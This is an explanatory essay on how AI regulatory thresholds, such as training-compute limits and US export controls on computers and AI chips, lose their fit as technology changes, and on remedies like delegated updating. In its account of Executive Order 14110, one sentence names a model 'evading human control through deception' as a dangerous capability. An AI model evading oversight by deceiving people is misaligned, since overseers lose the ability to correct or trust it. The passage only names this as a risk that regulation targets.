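# How AI regulatory triggers go out of date, and ways to keep them meaningful

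## What a regulatory trigger is and how it can go out of date

A regulatory trigger is the condition in a rule that decides who or what the rule applies to. Once something meets the condition, somebody has to report, test, register or stop. The best-known triggers in artificial intelligence are thresholds, which are set levels on some measure, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. Since 2023, lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento have used thresholds to single out the most capable models of the day, often called frontier models. A trigger that fits well when it is enacted can fit badly a few years later because its wording doesn't change with the technology.

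In Britain, anyone who flies a drone above a certain weight (the trigger) must first pass an online theory test and obtain a Flyer ID (the duty). On 1 January 2026 the threshold fell from 250 grams to 100, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules*, which brought the owners of some of the most popular drones under the duty. A trigger can also combine conditions. According to the Authority's guide *Getting what you need to fly legally*, a second duty, obtaining an Operator ID, applies to all drones of 250 grams or more, and to those between 100 and 250 grams only if they have a camera. Weight and the presence of a camera are both proxies, meaning easily checked facts that stand in for the harms the rules are meant to prevent, presumably injury for weight and loss of privacy for cameras.

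Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, was the first AI rule with a threshold of this sort. Its trigger was the use of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), companies that crossed the threshold had to notify the government of the training, report how they protected the finished model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The EU's AI Act still has a threshold of this kind, at 10^25 operations, and so does California law, at 10^26.

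### What the AI triggers measure

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Each adjustment takes a great many arithmetic operations, typically additions or multiplications of two numbers with a decimal point. Each of these is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train the model.

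The total is easy to confuse with the machine's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's performance to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, a developer would need a little over 10,000 A100s running for a year to reach 10^26 operations.

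Developers use compute in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general knowledge from a large and varied body of data. Post-training covers the changes the developer makes to the model between pre-training and release, such as fine-tuning on narrower data or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer the model towards better answers. Inference is running the finished model to respond to a request. A single response takes far less compute than a training run, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use more compute for inference than its developer used for training.

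Laws differ on which of these stages count towards a threshold. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, but a recital of the EU's AI Act calls for a cumulative figure that includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training, because the known statistical relationships between compute and performance described that stage and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute. They also reported that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, which counts against leaving it out. Their case has since weakened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy going wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference compute have both grown in relative importance. Yet *Beyond Training*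 (2026), which compares the existing threshold regimes, found none that attaches any obligation to inference.

Executive Order 14110, whose wording *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces, is a useful example because it contained all three kinds of AI trigger. Its broad definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Its threshold of 10^26 operations was to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions.

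Each kind of trigger has advantages for lawmakers. Training compute tends to rise with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, so the duties can begin early. The number of parameters is also objective and can be checked by an inspector, but it tracks performance less closely. A named capability is most closely tied to the danger, so the trigger still works when a new method produces the same ability with less compute. However, capabilities are much harder to measure, and developers and regulators generally have to wait until the model exists to do so.

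### Catching too much and too little

A trigger can be under-inclusive, missing models that pose the risk the rule was written for, or over-inclusive, catching models that do not. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* applies the work of the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer to emerging technologies. Schauer illustrated both errors with the road sign "Speed Limit 55", which catches some safe driving above 55 miles an hour and misses some dangerous driving below it. Any clear line will misclassify some cases, but the speed limit is still a better rule for most purposes than "drive safely", since drivers can follow it and police can enforce it without argument.

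A rule can fit its purpose less well as technology changes, even if its wording stays the same. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) illustrates this with a rule that law students have argued over for decades, "no vehicles in the park", and two imagined inventions. One is a bubble car, which is silent and clean and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The other is a hover car, which makes noise and fumes but flies above the park instead of driving through it. The rule bans the bubble car for no good reason and may not cover the hover car.

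A compute threshold can go out of date in the same way. Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at 100 units of compute, the minimum needed to train a model with some dangerous capability, and better algorithms then halve that minimum every year. After three years, 12.5 units are enough. A developer who uses at least 12.5 units but fewer than 100 can then build such a model without meeting the trigger, so the trigger has become under-inclusive.

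A 100-unit model in the third year is at least as capable as before, and probably much more so. The line therefore catches too much only if models at that level of ability pose less danger, for example because testing has shown them to be harmless or society has built up its defences. Cheaper chips make this over-inclusion worse because they bring universities and small firms above the line too. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that both errors will appear soon after any compute threshold takes effect. Heim and Koessler conclude that even the direction of the correction is unclear, since better algorithms are a reason to lower the line, while reassuring evidence, stronger defences and the burden on small developers are reasons to raise it.

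### Three causes of ageing

A trigger goes out of date when its wording was reasonable at the time the legislature chose it but something changed afterwards. Other triggers fit badly from the start because they were poorly drafted. Nevada's 2011 statute on driverless cars, for example, defined "autonomous vehicle" so loosely that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it.

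Often the proxy stops tracking the risk even when nobody is trying to evade the rule. Bennett Moses gives an example from the American range. Some states wanted to protect cattle drovers, so they let farmers claim for damage by straying animals only if the farmers had put up a proper fence. While fencing was expensive, that condition kept the range open. Then barbed wire made it cheap to enclose large tracts of land, and the statutes no longer had that effect. The same thing can happen to AI thresholds at two points, because compute stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* regards such nested proxies as especially likely to stop serving their purpose.

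In other cases, the regulated party adapts to avoid the trigger. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred its parties from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a circuit. Under the accepted reading, an object is not in orbit until it has completed a full circuit, so the weapon was lawful, and it could approach the United States outside the view of the early-warning radars. The Soviets did not agree to a ban that named fractional orbital missiles until 1979. Nvidia similarly redesigned its AI chips to fit under American export limits in 2022.

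Heim and Koessler think training compute is fairly hard to game in this way, because a developer who trains with less usually ends up with a weaker model. That holds when the model's design and training method stay the same. The argument is weaker when a developer can move operations to where they aren't counted, for example from training to inference.

The third cause is that the thing named in the rule disappears or changes form. In 1992 the US Congress expected digital audio tape to become the usual way to copy music at home, and it passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which added a royalty to the price of digital recorders. The Act's definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, so it excluded music on hard drives. Digital tape never caught on. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player,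 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover the device because it copied its music from a computer. The judges accepted that any manufacturer could now avoid the royalty by passing music through a hard drive, but they followed the text.

Setting a new number solves some of these problems better than others. If a threshold has drifted, a legislature can correct it, at least for a time, by moving it. A different level would not have fixed the trigger in the Audio Home Recording Act, which referred to the wrong kind of object.

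### Precise rules, broad standards and three remedies

Lawmakers have long had to choose how specific to make a law. Bennett Moses sets out the options from most specific to most general. A law could require every car to have anti-lock brakes, which favours one device. It could require every car to stop within a certain distance from a certain speed on a wet road, which treats all existing brakes alike but takes no account of a future car that protects people in some other way. Or it could require everyone to act so as to preserve human life, which no invention would make obsolete but which is too general to make any car maker change a design.

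*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), the classic economic treatment, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or regulator gives a standard its content afterwards. A rule costs more to write because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, but a standard costs more to use because every firm has to pay for advice on what a court might later decide, and the court then has to decide it. People also tend to know more about a rule's content than a standard's when they act, so their behaviour is more likely to reflect it.

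Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends mostly on how often the law will apply. In simplified notation, *R* is the extra cost of writing the rule, *s* is the cost of each application under a standard, *r* is the lower cost under a rule, and *n* is the number of applications. The rule is cheaper when *n*(*s* − *r*) is greater than *R*. If the rule costs an extra $10 million to write and saves $100,000 per application, it breaks even after 100 applications. Ageing lowers *n*, because only applications before the rule goes out of date count. If a rule needs rewriting every two years, it is cheaper than a standard only if its savings over those two years exceed *R*.

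Kaplow also separated this question from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can be elaborate and closely targeted, and a court can apply a standard crudely, so standards can also be over- or under-inclusive. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) favours general principles much more firmly. It argues that the common law's all-purpose tools already apply to new technologies, and that statutes passed in alarm replace them with "bespoke but brittle rules". By Kaplow's analysis, relying on general principles avoids the cost of drafting rules, but firms and courts then bear the cost of working out what the law requires case by case.

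Three ways to keep rules from going out of date recur in the debate over AI law. The first is technology-neutral drafting, which means writing a rule in terms of functions or effects rather than naming a technique or device. For example, a royalty on digital copying in general might well have covered the Rio music player. The main drawback of this approach is vagueness, since wording broad enough to cover every future invention may be too broad to guide anybody.

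Delegated updating lets an agency or technical body change a trigger without a new statute. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) points out that Congress has long left agencies to interpret its definitions. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, the European Commission can amend the EU's AI thresholds itself, whereas California's statute requires only an annual reassessment. The main drawback is weaker democratic control, because unelected officials decide whom the law covers.

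An outcome-based standard states the result to achieve or avoid and leaves the means to the regulated party, as the stopping-distance rule does for brakes. The main drawback is that compliance can be hard to prove. A car's stopping distance is easy to measure, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says the risk from an AI model is even harder to measure than its capabilities.

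## Export limits on computers and chips, from the 1990s to 2026

The United States has long required companies to get a licence before they sell powerful computers to countries such as Russia and China. From the early 1990s, the trigger was a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials raised the limit seven times between 1994 and 2002, then replaced MTOPS with another measure in 2006. In October 2022 they added a separate set of limits for AI chips. No other computing threshold has such a long record. The executive branch set most of the numbers, so the record also shows how updating works when lawmakers delegate it.

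The US government wanted to keep certain countries from using American computers to design nuclear weapons, missiles and submarines, while still letting American firms sell ordinary computers abroad. It used a computer's speed as a proxy for its military usefulness. This worked fairly well at first, because officials could easily tell a supercomputer from an office machine. Before the 1990s, only a few supercomputers existed, American firms made almost all of them, and they ran at speeds in the low hundreds of MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress.

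### How MTOPS rated a computer

MTOPS is a measure of speed, unlike the AI thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which are totals. *Computers* (1994), a notice from the Bureau of Export Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that then ran the controls, explains how exporters calculated it. They first worked out a rate for each "computing element", typically an arithmetic unit inside a processor, from the time it took to do a basic operation. For an element that handled only fixed-point numbers, whose decimal point stays in one place, the rate was one divided by three times the time for an addition. If an addition took a billionth of a second, the rate was about 333 million operations per second. Exporters then adjusted each rate for word length, the number of bits in each number the element worked on, and finally combined the results for all the elements in the machine.

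With this method, an exporter could calculate a machine's rating from its design before shipping it, and an official could check the calculation, without running a program. But two machines with the same rating could perform very differently. *Export Controls* (2000), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, found that the rating depended heavily, if not exclusively, on the processor's clock rate. The rating left out how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory and how its parts were connected. Officials, manufacturers and academics who met in December 1997 had already found that the performance of delivered systems differed from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

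### The limits from 1992 to 2002

At first the Bureau used one number to define a supercomputer. In January 1996 it divided the world into four tiers by security risk. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy any computer without a licence, and Tier 2, which included South Korea and much of Latin America, could buy machines of up to 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 included Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, and had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. The government refused nearly all sales of powerful computers to Tier 4 states, such as Iran and Libya.

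The table shows the speed above which an exporter needed a licence. The first two rows give the speed that defined a supercomputer, although some destinations had a lower limit in those years (260 MTOPS in 1994). The remaining rows give the limits for Tier 3 destinations.

| In effect from | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
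| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 |
| January 2000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, which is equivalent to doubling every year.

The United States negotiated the 1994 increase with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers. The United States wanted a limit of 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500.

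The 1996 limits rested on more analysis. The Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned a Stanford University study to identify the slowest machine the government could realistically control and the speeds at which important military work was done. According to GAO's 1998 summary, the study concluded that controlling machines below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and would damage the credibility of the controls. It found national security programs at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or more. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) used similar figures. It forecast that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available within two years and judged that those at 10,000 and above had a significant number of strategic uses. A limit could therefore be both enforceable and useful only within a narrow range of speeds.

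By 1999 the Bureau had raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS, above the level it had called strategic three years earlier. The military uses were as important as before. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), a GAO official's testimony to the Senate, cites the President's report to Congress, which acknowledged that computers in the newly freed range could be used for advanced aircraft design, antisubmarine warfare sensors and radar. The report argued that these computers would have needed controls if they had not been so widely available.

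The increases in 2000 followed the same reasoning. The White House (2000) said that processor speeds had grown exponentially since 1995, by a factor of eight in ordinary business and personal computers. According to GAO, officials set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS later that year, slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS that manufacturers expected from eight-processor computers early in 2001. The fastest mass-market chip in August 2000 ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers expected a 6,100-MTOPS chip that autumn.

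The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) gave another reason for raising the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, that buyers could link many personal computers together. The notice of the 2002 increase, published in the Federal Register (2002), the government's official journal, again cited widespread availability. McLoughlin and Fergusson relay a report that a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors and a rating of 190,000 MTOPS prompted this increase, which set the limit at exactly that figure.

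The argument for setting limits this way is that refusing to sell a machine achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere. Johnson's testimony supports part of this argument, because foreign buyers could assemble computers from processors and components, which the government did not generally control. But most of those parts came from American companies, whose overseas subsidiaries also had to obey American export rules, so availability was partly a result of American policy. Johnson also objected that officials had relied on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, instead of waiting for actual sales.

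Nobody in government had worked out how much each increase reduced security. GAO found that a 1998 study had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them between 20,000 and 28,000. The President's report on the increase to 28,000 discussed 22 applications. These lists are only a rough guide to danger, because engineers may have run a program on a faster computer than it needed. Still, they were the best available evidence about what the limit was supposed to protect, and officials made little use of them.

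### Desktop computers and the 1997 waiting period

In November 1997 Congress slowed the process down. The act, whose text Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the department, or one of the other agencies that reviewed the notice, objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a report and then waiting. The report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. (How far Congress may leave such choices to the executive is a question that returns in the debate over AI law.)

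The wait between the president's report and a new notification level was originally about 180 days. President Clinton sent his report on 26 July 1999. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), the civilian licensing limit rose to 12,300 MTOPS on 3 August, but the notification level and the military limit stayed at 2,000 until 23 January 2000. Until then, an exporter could sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a civilian in India without a licence but had to notify the government first. In the same notice, the Bureau described computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less as uncontrollable because they were so widely sold.

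Ordinary products were reaching the old limits during those months. The Arms Control Association put desktop computers with Intel's Pentium III at about 1,300 MTOPS in 1999 and reported that Intel expected to sell chips rated above 5,000 MTOPS the following year. Businesses were also buying machines with several such processors. Chips sold on their own had a separate limit of 1,200 MTOPS, and the Bureau of Export Administration said in a briefing that July that some already on the market exceeded it. The White House expected tens of thousands of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to be available within months.

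The best-known case is Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer launched in 1999 and a clear example of over-inclusion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*, the restrictions kept the 400 MHz model out of 50 countries. Apple ran a television advertisement presenting the machine as a weapon. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* says that Clinton had already announced the higher limit, but that it was not due to take effect until January 2000.

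McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 31 to 62 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1992. They also repeat an anecdote that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer that ran at 958 MTOPS, slower than a Pentium III desktop. Fighter design was no less sensitive in 2004, but any limit low enough to cover that Cray would also have covered nearly every new computer on sale.

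Computerworld's *U.S. government eases computer export rules* reported that Clinton wanted Congress to shorten the wait to one month to keep up with technological change. Congress cut it to 60 days in October 2000, so the next notification level, 85,000 MTOPS, took effect in March 2001, only two months after the President's report.

The statutory wait explains only a small part of the delay. The 1996 limits were supposed to last 18 to 24 months, but the civilian limit stayed in place for about 43. The Arms Control Association reported that observers had expected the 1999 revision since the beginning of that year, but that the administration put it off to avoid partisan attacks. A congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox was then investigating the transfer of American technology to China. From mid-1999 the administration reviewed the limits every six months, as Clinton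 (1999) told Congress it would, and the changes came much closer together. The President had already had the authority to raise the licensing limits before then, but no fixed date for using it.

The reports that Congress required for these increases were disappointing. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification for the increase to 190,000 did not fully address the act's requirements. GAO had found the same problem with earlier justifications. It suggested that Congress insist on full compliance before any further change. GAO later closed that recommendation as "not implemented" and concluded that the executive branch had revised the thresholds several times without adequate justification. The waiting period delayed exporters by months and gave Congress a chance to object, but Congress did not get the risk analysis that might have helped it decide whether to object.

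### Clusters and the limits of a better number

Raising the limit could deal with faster chips but not with clusters, in which many ordinary computers share the work of one large calculation. The rule applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could import a hundred computers below the limit and connect them. GAO reported that by May 1999 people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the civilian limit was 7,000. One cluster pictured in its report was at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

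GAO called the control system ineffective for this reason. That judgment may be slightly too strong. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the auditors that clusters were much harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data between machines by hand. In its review of the 2002 increase, GAO argued that the higher limit would let countries of concern buy computers that they had struggled to build themselves. The earlier limit evidently still hindered them somewhat, even though a determined buyer could get around it.

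Exporters also needed a licence to sell a computer of any speed to nuclear, chemical, biological or missile projects in Tier 3. A rule based on the buyer's purpose does not go out of date when chips improve, but enforcing it requires finding out what the buyer is doing. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licensing rules. A computer from Sun Microsystems reached a Chinese military research institute through a distributor in Hong Kong. China did not allow American inspectors to visit exported computers until 1998, and in January 2002 an official told Congress that about 700 inspections were overdue. Johnson pointed out that inspectors could confirm where a computer was but not what it was calculating.

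By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, had all recommended abandoning MTOPS, but they disagreed about what to do instead. The Board, which advises the Pentagon, preferred to control software. CSIS thought no measure of hardware would work and wanted to end the computer controls. Another proposal was to restrict the fast network equipment that joins computers into a cluster, but critics replied that it was cheap and available from other countries. Defenders of MTOPS argued that an imperfect common measure was better than none. Clinton also came to favour ending the controls before he left office in January 2001, but the 1997 act prevented this. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act.

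### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security, formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, replaced the old formula. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted Adjusted Peak Performance, which the United States and 39 other countries had agreed on in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum for coordinating export controls. The new formula counts only arithmetic on floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long, which scientists use for precise simulations. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). A computer with vector processors reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and one with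 ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion.

The formula corrected two faults in MTOPS. Cheap processors had gained special circuits for sound and video, which work on short numbers. MTOPS counted those operations, and so overstated an ordinary machine's scientific power by up to a factor of two. MTOPS also gave a rack of commodity processors the same rating as a custom-built vector supercomputer, which was more useful for weapons research. The new formula used weights to distinguish between them. It was also simpler to calculate, because it relied on figures the industry already used.

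Clusters remained a problem. The Bureau explained that 0.75 WT took account of the commodity clusters that China already had on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so the limit was set above the performance that clusters had made impossible to control. The Bureau predicted that licence applications for high-performance computers would fall by about 90 percent over the next six months, a drop of six applications. The licensing system, which had once worried the makers of desktop computers, was by then handling about one application a month.

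The same notice shows how hard it is to keep every rule up to date. A section on sales to military and police buyers in countries that supported terrorism still exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS. The exemption had made sense when the general control level was 260 MTOPS. After that level rose to 2,000 in 1998, no controlled computer could qualify, but officials "repeatedly overlooked" the exemption until 2006. Elsewhere in the rules, a limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's old 386 processor, still applied to terrorist-supporting states, and the Bureau kept it after converting it to 0.00001 WT.

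Limits set with the new measure also needed regular increases, and these could be slow. According to a later rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the Wassenaar countries agreed in December 2009 to raise the limit. The President sent Congress a report on the change in February 2011. The new measure was easier to calculate, but the 1997 act still required this report before the United States could adopt an increase agreed internationally.

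### The AI chip limits of October 2022

Adjusted Peak Performance, the 2006 formula, did not count the operations that were most important for AI. It had removed operations on short numbers because they exaggerated a machine's usefulness for science. Developers later found that they could train neural networks with 16-bit numbers, and sometimes shorter ones, so chip makers built processors that were extremely fast at short arithmetic and much slower at 64-bit arithmetic.

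On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a separate test for chips bound for China, aiming to limit the country's ability to train advanced AI models and run military simulations. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing power score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations the chip could perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed.

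For Nvidia's A100, multiplying 312 trillion operations per second by 16 bits gives a score of 4,992, just over the threshold, and the chip's connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The rule included connection speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results. In effect, the government had returned to controlling the connections that link a cluster, this time those built into the chip.

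Because the test required both conditions, a company could avoid it by changing either one. Within about a month Nvidia had announced the A800, which had the same processing power as the A100 but a slower connection of 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it confirmed a Chinese version of its newer H100, the H800, with the connection cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800 still had more than three times the rule's threshold for processing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to make better use of the slower connections.

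Nvidia adapted lawfully by designing the A800 and H800 around the limit, much as the Soviet Union did with the orbital missile described earlier. In the 1990s, by contrast, Apple and Intel reached the MTOPS limit by accident as they built faster computers for the general market. Regulators can anticipate general progress by looking at manufacturers' plans, as Clinton's officials did, but it is much harder to anticipate a product that will be designed in response to the rule.

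### Total processing performance and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau stopped using connection speed as a criterion. The new main measure, total processing performance, was essentially the old processing figure. Any chip designed for data centres that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800.

The Bureau added a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only parts made with relatively advanced manufacturing. Without it, a company could have divided one large chip into several small ones, each scoring below 4,800, and sold them to be rejoined. Dividing a chip this way lowers the performance of each piece but leaves its density unchanged, so a chip scoring at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. A second band, with somewhat lighter treatment, began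 at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The measure dealt with clustering more carefully than anything in the MTOPS rules, although it could not prevent a buyer from using more of the permitted chips.

The revision also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers used mainly in personal computers, because it scored about 5,300. Nvidia then made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scored about 4,700.

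Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, fitted the second band just as closely. It scored 2,368, just below the nearest limit of 2,400, and its density was about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for a chip with that score. On these measures it was far weaker than the H100, which scored about 15,800. But its memory could deliver around 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. When a model writes text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 was therefore poor for training a large model but very good for running one. The 2023 test did not measure memory speed, and it no longer measured connection speed.

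The Bureau extended its controls to memory in stages. In December 2024 it restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in AI chips, when sold separately. The H20 remained legal because its memory came in the same package as its processor. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory or connection speed. This was about sixteen months after the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised in December 2023 that if a chip was redesigned to get around the limit, she would control it "the very next day".

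The policy loosened in 2025. In July the Trump administration said it would grant licences for the H20, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25 percent. A January 2026 rule put this into effect. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse applications for China, but they would now consider them case by case if the chip scored below 21,000 and had a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 scores about 15,800. Exporters also had to meet other conditions, including a cap on Chinese sales relative to sales of the same product in the United States. The rule kept the original figure of 4,800 as the test for whether a chip needed a licence, and used the new figures only to decide how officials treated the application.

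The chip limits had some effect, despite the A800 and H20. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Nvidia had to give up a large part of a chip's performance to stay below the 2023 limits, so the redesigned product was worse for at least some purposes. Each update also improved the measure by covering a feature the previous one had missed. But each gap stayed open for a year or more, long enough for Chinese companies to buy chips in large quantities. The changes of 2025 and 2026 had a different cause from the increases of the 1990s. Foreign competitors were not widely selling an equivalent to the H200 when the administration decided to allow its export. The limit moved because the government had changed its mind about how much risk to accept, and a better measure would not have prevented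 this.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, the Bureau published the Biden administration's last attempt, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips largely without restriction, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. Most of the world was in the third group, which faced limits on the total processing performance it could import. Each country in this group had a basic allocation of 790 million in total processing performance up to the end of 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, with larger amounts for approved companies. By limiting the combined performance of a country's imports, the rule addressed the weakness that GAO had found in 2000, when the limit applied to each machine but not to how many a country bought.

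The rule also introduced the first American export limit on AI models themselves. It covered model weights, the parameters that training produces. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training. The Bureau required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose developer had not published its weights, if its training had used 10^26 operations or more. The rule did not control open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

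The Bureau exempted any closed model that was less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if the closed model was above the 10^26 threshold. Otherwise, once open-weight models caught up, the government would have been restricting exports of closed models while foreign buyers could download better ones for free. The exemption had no immediate effect because the largest open-weight models were below 10^26 when the rule came out. Once a developer released an open-weight model above that figure, the limit would rise without a new rule, a waiting period or a report to Congress.

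This would have automated the old test of availability. Clinton's officials had asked manufacturers what they would soon be selling and set the limit slightly above that. The 2025 rule would have been based on what developers had already released, which also addresses Johnson's complaint that officials relied on forecasts. (A threshold defined relative to other models is also one of the options for the EU's AI Act.) Someone would still have had to decide which open model was best, and the answer can depend on the task.

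The exemption could raise the limit above 10^26 but could not lower it as algorithms improved. It also treated availability as a reason to stop controlling a model, whether or not the model was safe. That is reasonable for export controls, since a licence cannot take back weights that are already on the internet. There is less reason to use the same formula in a law that requires safety testing, because the developer of a closed model can still test it after a competitor has published a similar one.

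Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the requirements would burden American companies and the middle group would damage relations with dozens of countries. It did not single out the self-adjusting limit, which had never been used.

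## Why training compute tells less and less about what a model can do

The 10^26 threshold in the abandoned diffusion rule, like those of the EU and California, relied on the fact that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. This is still broadly true of models built by the same methods. But since 2024, developers have gained much of their new capability from methods that add little or no training compute.

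### Compute as a first filter

As a developer adds compute, a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, falls along a fairly smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the link between loss and danger is less regular. A steady fall in loss can bring a sudden jump in a particular skill, and the harm a skill does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

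They still recommend using training compute, but only to pick out the few models worth examining. Regulators would then test those models to decide what safeguards they need. The US Environmental Protection Agency does something similar when it checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before studying the ecological risk in detail. A crude filter does little harm if being picked out leads only to a report and some tests.

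Compute works well as a trigger because it is available early and outsiders can check it. A cloud provider can confirm the figure from its own records without seeing the model's design. A compute threshold also leaves out small firms, at least at first, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, and for a run of 10^25 about $7 million.

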